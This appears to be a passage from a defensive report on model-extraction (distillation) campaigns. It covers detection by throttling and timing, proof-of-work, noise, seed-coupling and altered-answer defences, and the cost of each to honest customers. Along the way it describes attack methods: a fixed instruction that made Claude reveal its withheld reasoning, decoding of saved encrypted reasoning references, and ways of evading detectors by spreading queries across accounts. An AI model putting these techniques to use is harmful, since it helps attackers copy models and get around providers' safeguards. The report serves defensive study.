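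To judge the result, the provider compares the actual schedule of throttled weeks with all the schedules the coin could have produced. Over 12 weeks there are 4,094, excluding the two in which it throttles the group every week or never. The p-value is the share of schedules under which the difference in the other accounts' traffic would have been at least as large as the one observed. The test remains valid when traffic changes from week to week, and an attacker can't distort it in advance by sending misleading traffic. But it needs at least seven weeks to produce a p-value below 1%. With six weeks there are only 62 schedules, so the p-value is 1.6% even if the actual schedule gives the largest difference of all.

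In simulations on the WildChat data, the test raised one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign. When the suspected group held about half of the colluding accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to the colluding accounts outside the group. It missed campaigns that did not move their work, but those campaigns lost 40% of their queries. In a population of 10,000, the suspected group already contained all 50 colluding accounts, so the campaign had no other accounts to move its work to.

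The test often flags honest teams, because a company may run one queue of jobs through 20 accounts and automatically switch to another when one slows down. When half of such a team's accounts were under suspicion, the test raised an alarm in 82% to 98% of runs. It reliably shows that accounts share work, but sharing work is not in itself an offence. At the precision of Khilar's detectors in large populations, throttling would also slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign detected. A three-month experiment is also slow compared with campaigns that finish in days or weeks.

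### Timing as a further signal

The software that divides a campaign's work among its accounts can leave a trace that has nothing to do with the content of the queries. In a follow-up study, Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times at which each request arrives and its answer ends. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before it sends the next request. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the number of requests in progress stays close to eight. With Xᵢ as the number of requests that account i has in progress, Khilar calculates

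R = Var(X₁ + … + X₄₀) / (Var(X₁) + … + Var(X₄₀)).

One test divides the variance of a group's total query rate by the sum of the variances of each account's rate. The ratio is about 1 for independent users, because their variances add, and well below 1 for accounts that take turns, because one becomes busy when another goes idle.

Detection by timing works best when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Khilar tested this on a live system with 742 keys and on records of between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts. Starting from 20% of the campaign's accounts, the method used timing to rank the rest within 20 minutes for several common types of software. A randomly chosen account from the campaign ranked above a randomly chosen account outside it 92% to 100% of the time. Without any known accounts to start from, the search failed on the real records.

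The records also contained two groups, of 46 and 56 real accounts, that took turns so evenly that Khilar's method labelled them relays. Timing may therefore expose some relays that analysis of the queries would miss. But a relay that sends its users' requests at a steady pace through randomly chosen accounts doesn't produce this even turn-taking. An honest company that spreads one queue over ten keys also looks the same as a campaign.

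The provider can also delay the ends of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and check whether requests on other accounts start correspondingly late. This test is gentler than throttling because customers would hardly notice the delays, but a match would still show only that the accounts share software.

A campaign can escape the timing tests by running its accounts independently. In Khilar's experiments, this did not slow the campaign under generous limits. When limits were tight and the campaign could run only a few requests at once, it kept 55% to 61% of its speed. A rate limit that an attacker can get around by rotating accounts may therefore still help, because the timing tests can detect accounts used in rotation.

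### Limits during the first two hours

Classifiers that examine prompts can act much faster than these statistical tests. According to October 2026 figures cited in Khilar's follow-up, Anthropic's classifiers close tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of their joining a campaign, and fewer than 0.1% of cases are false positives. If that rate refers to honest accounts, a service with a million of them could wrongly ban up to 1,000. The classifiers also miss accounts whose prompts look ordinary. In Khilar's earlier tests, even when a group detector succeeded, it identified only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts.

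The limit for new customers determines how much an attacker can collect from an account before a classifier catches it. An account in Anthropic's Start tier can just reach its spending cap in two hours, so 44 accounts caught after two hours could still collect a million short answers from Claude Fable 5.2. With a starting limit of 100 queries a day, the attacker would need 10,000 accounts.

Sending queries slowly doesn't help an attacker whose accounts are banned after two hours. At 850 queries a day, the average during Alibaba's peak, an account would send about 70 before the ban. If the account cost $20, that would add 28 cents to each query, about 13 times the price of a short answer from Fable 5.2.

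## Making each query cost more or teach less

Besides closing accounts or slowing them down, a provider that suspects extraction can make each answer more expensive to get, which raises the price c in the cost-per-query formula, or less useful for training, which raises the query budget Q. Some of these measures treat a query the same way whoever sends it. Others track each account, so an attacker can weaken them by spreading queries across accounts, just as with a rate limit.

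### Puzzles that get harder as an account learns more

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that makes callers spend computing time on a puzzle before they receive an answer. The server sends the caller a random string, and the caller has to find an ending for it such that a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number of random-looking bits, gives a result starting with k zeros. The caller can only try one ending after another, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single attempt.

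To set k, the provider estimates how much the answers reveal about the model's training data. It trains up to 250 extra models on parts of that data and has them vote on each image. The more their votes disagree, the more the answer reveals. The provider adds up these amounts for each account and subtracts an ordinary customer's expected total for the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the time a puzzle should take grows as aˣ, with a = 1.0075 in the experiments.

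The table shows how long it took to get all the answers from a classifier of handwritten digits and from one of small photographs. MixMatch is an attack that uses images of the kind the model was built for.

| Sender | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user, digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Knockoff Nets, digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours |
| Generated images, digits | 2 million | 4 hours | 3.2 days |
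| MixMatch, digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Honest user, photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds |
| Knockoff Nets, photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| MixMatch, photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds |

The puzzles slowed Knockoff Nets by a factor of 289 on digits and 161 on photographs, but they slowed MixMatch no more than they slowed an honest user. MixMatch also produced the most accurate copies. The defence therefore works almost only against attackers who lack suitable images.

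Even the large slowdowns cost an attacker little money. Assuming a rented processor core costs 5 cents an hour, 5.9 hours of puzzles cost about 30 cents, or $0.00003 per query. An attacker can also avoid most of the delay by solving many puzzles at once on separate machines.

Spreading queries across accounts makes the puzzles easier because the provider keeps a separate total for each account. Suppose an attacker's queries add up to an excess x of 930. On a single account, the last puzzles would take roughly 1,040 times as long as the first (1.0075⁹³⁰). If the queries are split evenly across ten accounts, each account reaches an excess of only 93, and its last puzzles take twice as long as its first.

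As Dziedzic and colleagues reply, the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account, but these puzzles are easy. A better idea of theirs is to set each puzzle's difficulty by what that query alone reveals, so that it requires the same computation from any account. They left this version to future work. It would also give an honest customer a puzzle of full difficulty for an unusual image, with no reduction for a history of ordinary queries.

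Honest users wait longer and use more electricity. The design allows for queries to take up to twice the normal time, and customers with slow computers would wait longer than those with fast ones.

### Noise, scrambling and random labels

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, designed a defence with multiple accounts in mind. They protect encoders, models that turn an image into a long list of numbers on which customers train classifiers of their own. A customer usually needs an encoder for one kind of image, whereas someone copying it wants to cover everything it can do. The provider therefore sorts the lists it has sent to each account into 4,096 buckets, with similar lists in the same bucket. It then adds random noise whose size σ depends on the share C of buckets that the account has reached. With the settings used in the main tests, this comes to

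σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5 C) − 1).

With 50,000 queries, ordinary tasks reached less than 30% of the buckets, where the noise level σ is about 0.0002 and harmless. About 100,000 varied photographs reached 80%, where σ is 1. Classifiers were already reduced to guessing when σ was about 0.5.

An attacker could keep C low by sending a different kind of image through each account. To counter this, B4B also scrambles each account's lists differently, for example by reordering the numbers. The customer can still train a classifier because the scrambling stays the same within an account. But to combine lists from two accounts, an attacker has to send the same images through both and learn how to convert one account's lists into the other's. The test with two accounts used 10,000 shared images for this.

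The next table shows how well the copies worked on photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10%.

| Accounts | Queries per account | Defence | Accuracy with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | None | 68.1% |
| 1 | 100,000 | B4B | 12.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | B4B | 39.6% |
| 3 | 33,300 | B4B | 33.9% |
| 4 | 25,000 | B4B | 34.0% |
| 5 | 20,000 | B4B | 32.7% |
| 6 | 16,700 | B4B | 26.6% |

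Every split gave the attacker a better copy than one account with the same total number of queries. But none came close to the undefended result, and going beyond two accounts made the copy worse. Dubiński and colleagues report that with ten accounts, no usable data remains. This is probably because the total was fixed at 100,000 queries, so each of the ten accounts would use its entire 10,000 to learn the conversion. An attacker with more queries could continue, but would use about 10,000 per account on the conversion. In most of the 2026 campaigns, the average account sent far fewer than 10,000 queries in total.

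Honest users lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but a business with two accounts couldn't combine the lists it had stored from each. The scrambling is also no use for a chatbot, because all its customers need readable text.

*D-ADD* protects image classifiers by giving suspicious accounts random labels. It compares an account's last 16 or 32 queries with the model's training images, class by class, and treats the account as malicious if the two differ too much. With this defence, a copy of a photograph classifier made with Knockoff Nets got 12.4% of test images right instead of 87.1%. The protected model's accuracy stayed at 94.3%.

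The D-ADD paper argues that an attacker would need thousands of accounts, because the detector needs so few queries to judge each one. It assumes that Knockoff Nets takes six million queries, although 50,000 were enough for the 87.1% copy in the paper's own test. If the attacker abandons each account after 16 queries, 50,000 queries take 3,125 accounts. The early queries from each account may well get through, because the provider fills a new account's record with training images, and the attacker's queries replace them one at a time.

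Attackers can get thousands of accounts: Anthropic counted about 24,000 in the three campaigns it reported in February 2026. But data is expensive if each account yields only 16 useful answers. At $20 each, accounts would add $1.25 to the cost of every query, and even at 26 cents they would add 1.6 cents. D-ADD thus works like a very short account lifetime, as long as attack queries look different from honest ones. An attacker whose images resemble those of honest users would escape it, as they would the puzzles.

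The same assumption can hurt honest customers. The developers also tested honest queries with images from a different source than the training data. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of these, only 2% to 6% of attack queries passed, but one honest query in twenty would have received a random label. A provider can choose a more lenient threshold, but more attack queries will then pass. For a clinic that sends scans from a new machine, a random label without a warning is much worse than a refusal.

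### Giving different accounts the same randomness

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LADS, that doesn't require the provider to decide which accounts are suspicious. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, so a question gets a slightly different answer each time. The computer generates these random choices from a starting number called a seed. With LADS, the provider groups questions by meaning and derives the seed from the group and the number of questions the account has asked in it.

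An account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers vary as they would without the defence. But two accounts that each send their third question in a group get the same seed. If their questions are alike, the answers will be too, so the attacker pays twice for one training example.

In the simplest case, where the question makes no difference, K accounts with T queries each collect only T different answers instead of K × T. Diao and colleagues calculate what this does to the gap between a student's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to

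1/√(K T) normally, and 1/√T under LADS.

With 100 accounts, the bound is ten times as large under LADS. Adding accounts no longer helps the attacker, who must instead send more queries through each account, where a rate limit can restrict them. When questions differ, the rate becomes 1/√(N T), where N is the number of groups the campaign covers. The defence is therefore strongest when N is much smaller than the number of accounts.

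In the language tests, the attacker sent a large Qwen model ten rewordings of each question and trained smaller models on the answers. The provider gave similar questions the same seed only 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect grouping. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

| Benchmark and student | Before training | Normal answers | LADS answers | Share of the gain kept |
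|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The students still kept more than half of what they would have gained. The test also favoured the defence. An attacker who asks 59,000 different questions, as the s1 team did, gives the provider fewer near-duplicates to link. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could keep similar questions within one account. In this test, sending all ten rewordings through the same account would have avoided most of the overlap.

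Weak coupling may achieve little. In a separate test with an image generator and 50 accounts, full coupling raised the student's error score from 8.5 to 29.8 (lower is better). With the coupling and the accuracy of the grouping both set to 70%, the score rose only to 9.2.

A customer with one account loses nothing, although two strangers who ask the same question may receive the same poem or slogan. Researchers who query from many accounts to study how much a model's answers vary would underestimate the variation. Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer these researchers approved access without the coupling.

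### Withholding the reasoning

Companies that sell frontier models already withhold the text most useful for training. The s1 and R1 student models learned from long chains of reasoning as well as from final answers. OpenAI keeps this "protected reasoning" out of its answers, and Anthropic shows a summary of it. An attacker gets the same summary from every account, so spreading queries across accounts does not by itself weaken this defence. Extra accounts give an attacker more chances to look for a way around it.

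Attackers found several ways to get the reasoning that Claude's API withholds. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. In place of the full reasoning, the API returns an encrypted reference that lets Claude use that reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new sessions.

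With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning in a conversation. Attackers commonly edit this earlier context to make Claude reveal what it has withheld. Opening more new accounts doesn't get around the restriction, but using an old account or a stolen key might, which makes both more valuable to an attacker. The restriction also stops honest new users from having their programs shorten or correct earlier messages in a long session.

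Hiding the full reasoning may protect less than providers hope. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students with reinforcement learning after distillation, as a real competitor probably would. Data that is easy to get from current APIs then improved reasoning as much as data from attacks that extract the full hidden text. Some defences that had looked effective right after distillation also failed. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is likely to fail if an attacker can reconstruct the approximate reasoning from what it reveals. Diao and colleagues tested their students right after distillation, so the losses in their table might also shrink with further training.

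The most favourable figures come from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), which reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That might not be enough against the largest campaign, Alibaba's, because the same cut to its more than 151 million exchanges would leave between 1.5 and 15 million, more than the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 students. However, students may learn less from each remaining exchange than before, and Anthropic can only count the harvesting it recognises.

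Safeguards on a model's answers can also drive an attacker to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its attacks. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Weaker safeguards on an older model can therefore undo some of the protection a provider gains on its newest one.

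### Altering answers for suspected extractors

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected extractors to reduce the benefit of a campaign. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, explain why a provider might prefer this to closing an account. A ban alerts the attacker, who can cheaply open another account. An attacker who keeps receiving plausible answers continues to pay for them and may notice the problem only after training a student model. If an account costs $20 and has a $500 spending cap, an immediate ban costs the attacker $20, while altered answers up to the cap cost $520. If the attacker uses a stolen key, however, the key's owner pays for the queries.

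Ngo and Chattopadhyay change how the model reasons and leave most final answers correct. They have the model answer the same questions normally and in a particular style, then calculate the average difference v in its internal activity. For a suspected extractor, the provider adds this difference while the model writes. If x is the model's internal activity at one token, it becomes

x + α |x| v / |v|,

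where α sets the strength. One style adds a digression about an irrelevant problem, and another starts down a wrong path before correcting itself. The other two are loose thinking aloud and dense jargon. The provider switches between the styles at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to recognise and remove them.

Student models from several families learned less from the altered answers, and the method added little computing time. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that two earlier methods sometimes produced unnatural text, such as nonsense words, which an attacker could spot. The advisory warns that Chinese AI companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An attacker with many accounts could also ask the same question from several of them and compare the answers.

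The method needs a detector, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the provider has one. They mention an unusually large number of queries in a short time as a possible sign, but an attacker who spreads queries out avoids showing it. If the detector flagged 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, as Khilar's group detectors did when they succeeded, and every account sent the same number of queries, 69% to 88% of the attacker's data would still be clean.

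### Honest customers who get altered answers

If a provider with a million customers altered the answers of every flagged account, a signal that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest accounts would leave almost 5,000 honest customers paying full price for worse output. These customers may blame the model, the question or their own software, whereas someone whose account is closed knows it and can appeal.

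A relay or a reseller also passes altered answers on to people who have no part in the extraction, such as Moonshot's customers.

The possibility of secret changes can harm researchers as much as the changes themselves. A researcher who splits a benchmark among several accounts and triggers a detector like Khilar's might publish scores for a model that ordinary customers never see. Even if the final answers stayed correct, a study of how the model reasons would describe a style the provider chose for flagged accounts. Other researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the results, and none of them could later rule out that their own account had been flagged.

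A provider could reduce this harm by altering answers only for accounts with strong evidence against them and asking the rest for identification. It could also promise verified researchers in writing that it won't alter their answers, and keep a record of every changed answer so that it can notify customers it wrongly suspected. Announcing the practice in general terms would reveal little, since attackers already check for it.

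### The measures compared

Most of the defences for image models have no tested equivalent for language models. The table lists what each measure adds to a query and how well it works when queries come from many accounts.

| Measure | What it adds per query | Effect of spreading across accounts | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work, total per account | Computing time, about 2 seconds for Knockoff Nets on digits | Makes the puzzles easier | Up to twice the waiting time, more on slow computers |
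| Proof of work, priced per query | Computing time that depends on the query (untested) | Should have none | Longer waits for unusual queries |
| B4B | Noise, plus a conversion problem between accounts | Helps at first, but each account needs about 10,000 shared queries | Under one point of accuracy, and accounts can't share stored data |
| D-ADD | A random label once the account looks malicious | Works if each account sends only a few queries, at $1.25 per query for $20 accounts | Random labels for customers with unusual images |
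| LADS | Nothing within one account, near-duplicate answers between accounts | Triggers the defence, unless similar questions stay in one account | None with one account, too little variety for researchers with many |
| Summarised reasoning | Less to learn from each answer | None directly, but more chances to find a way around it | Customers can't see the full reasoning |
| Limits on editing context | An obstacle to recovering hidden reasoning | None for new accounts, but older ones may be exempt | New customers have less control over long sessions |
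| Altered style of reasoning | Answers that teach a student less | Leaves unflagged accounts with clean answers | Wrongly flagged customers get worse output without knowing it |
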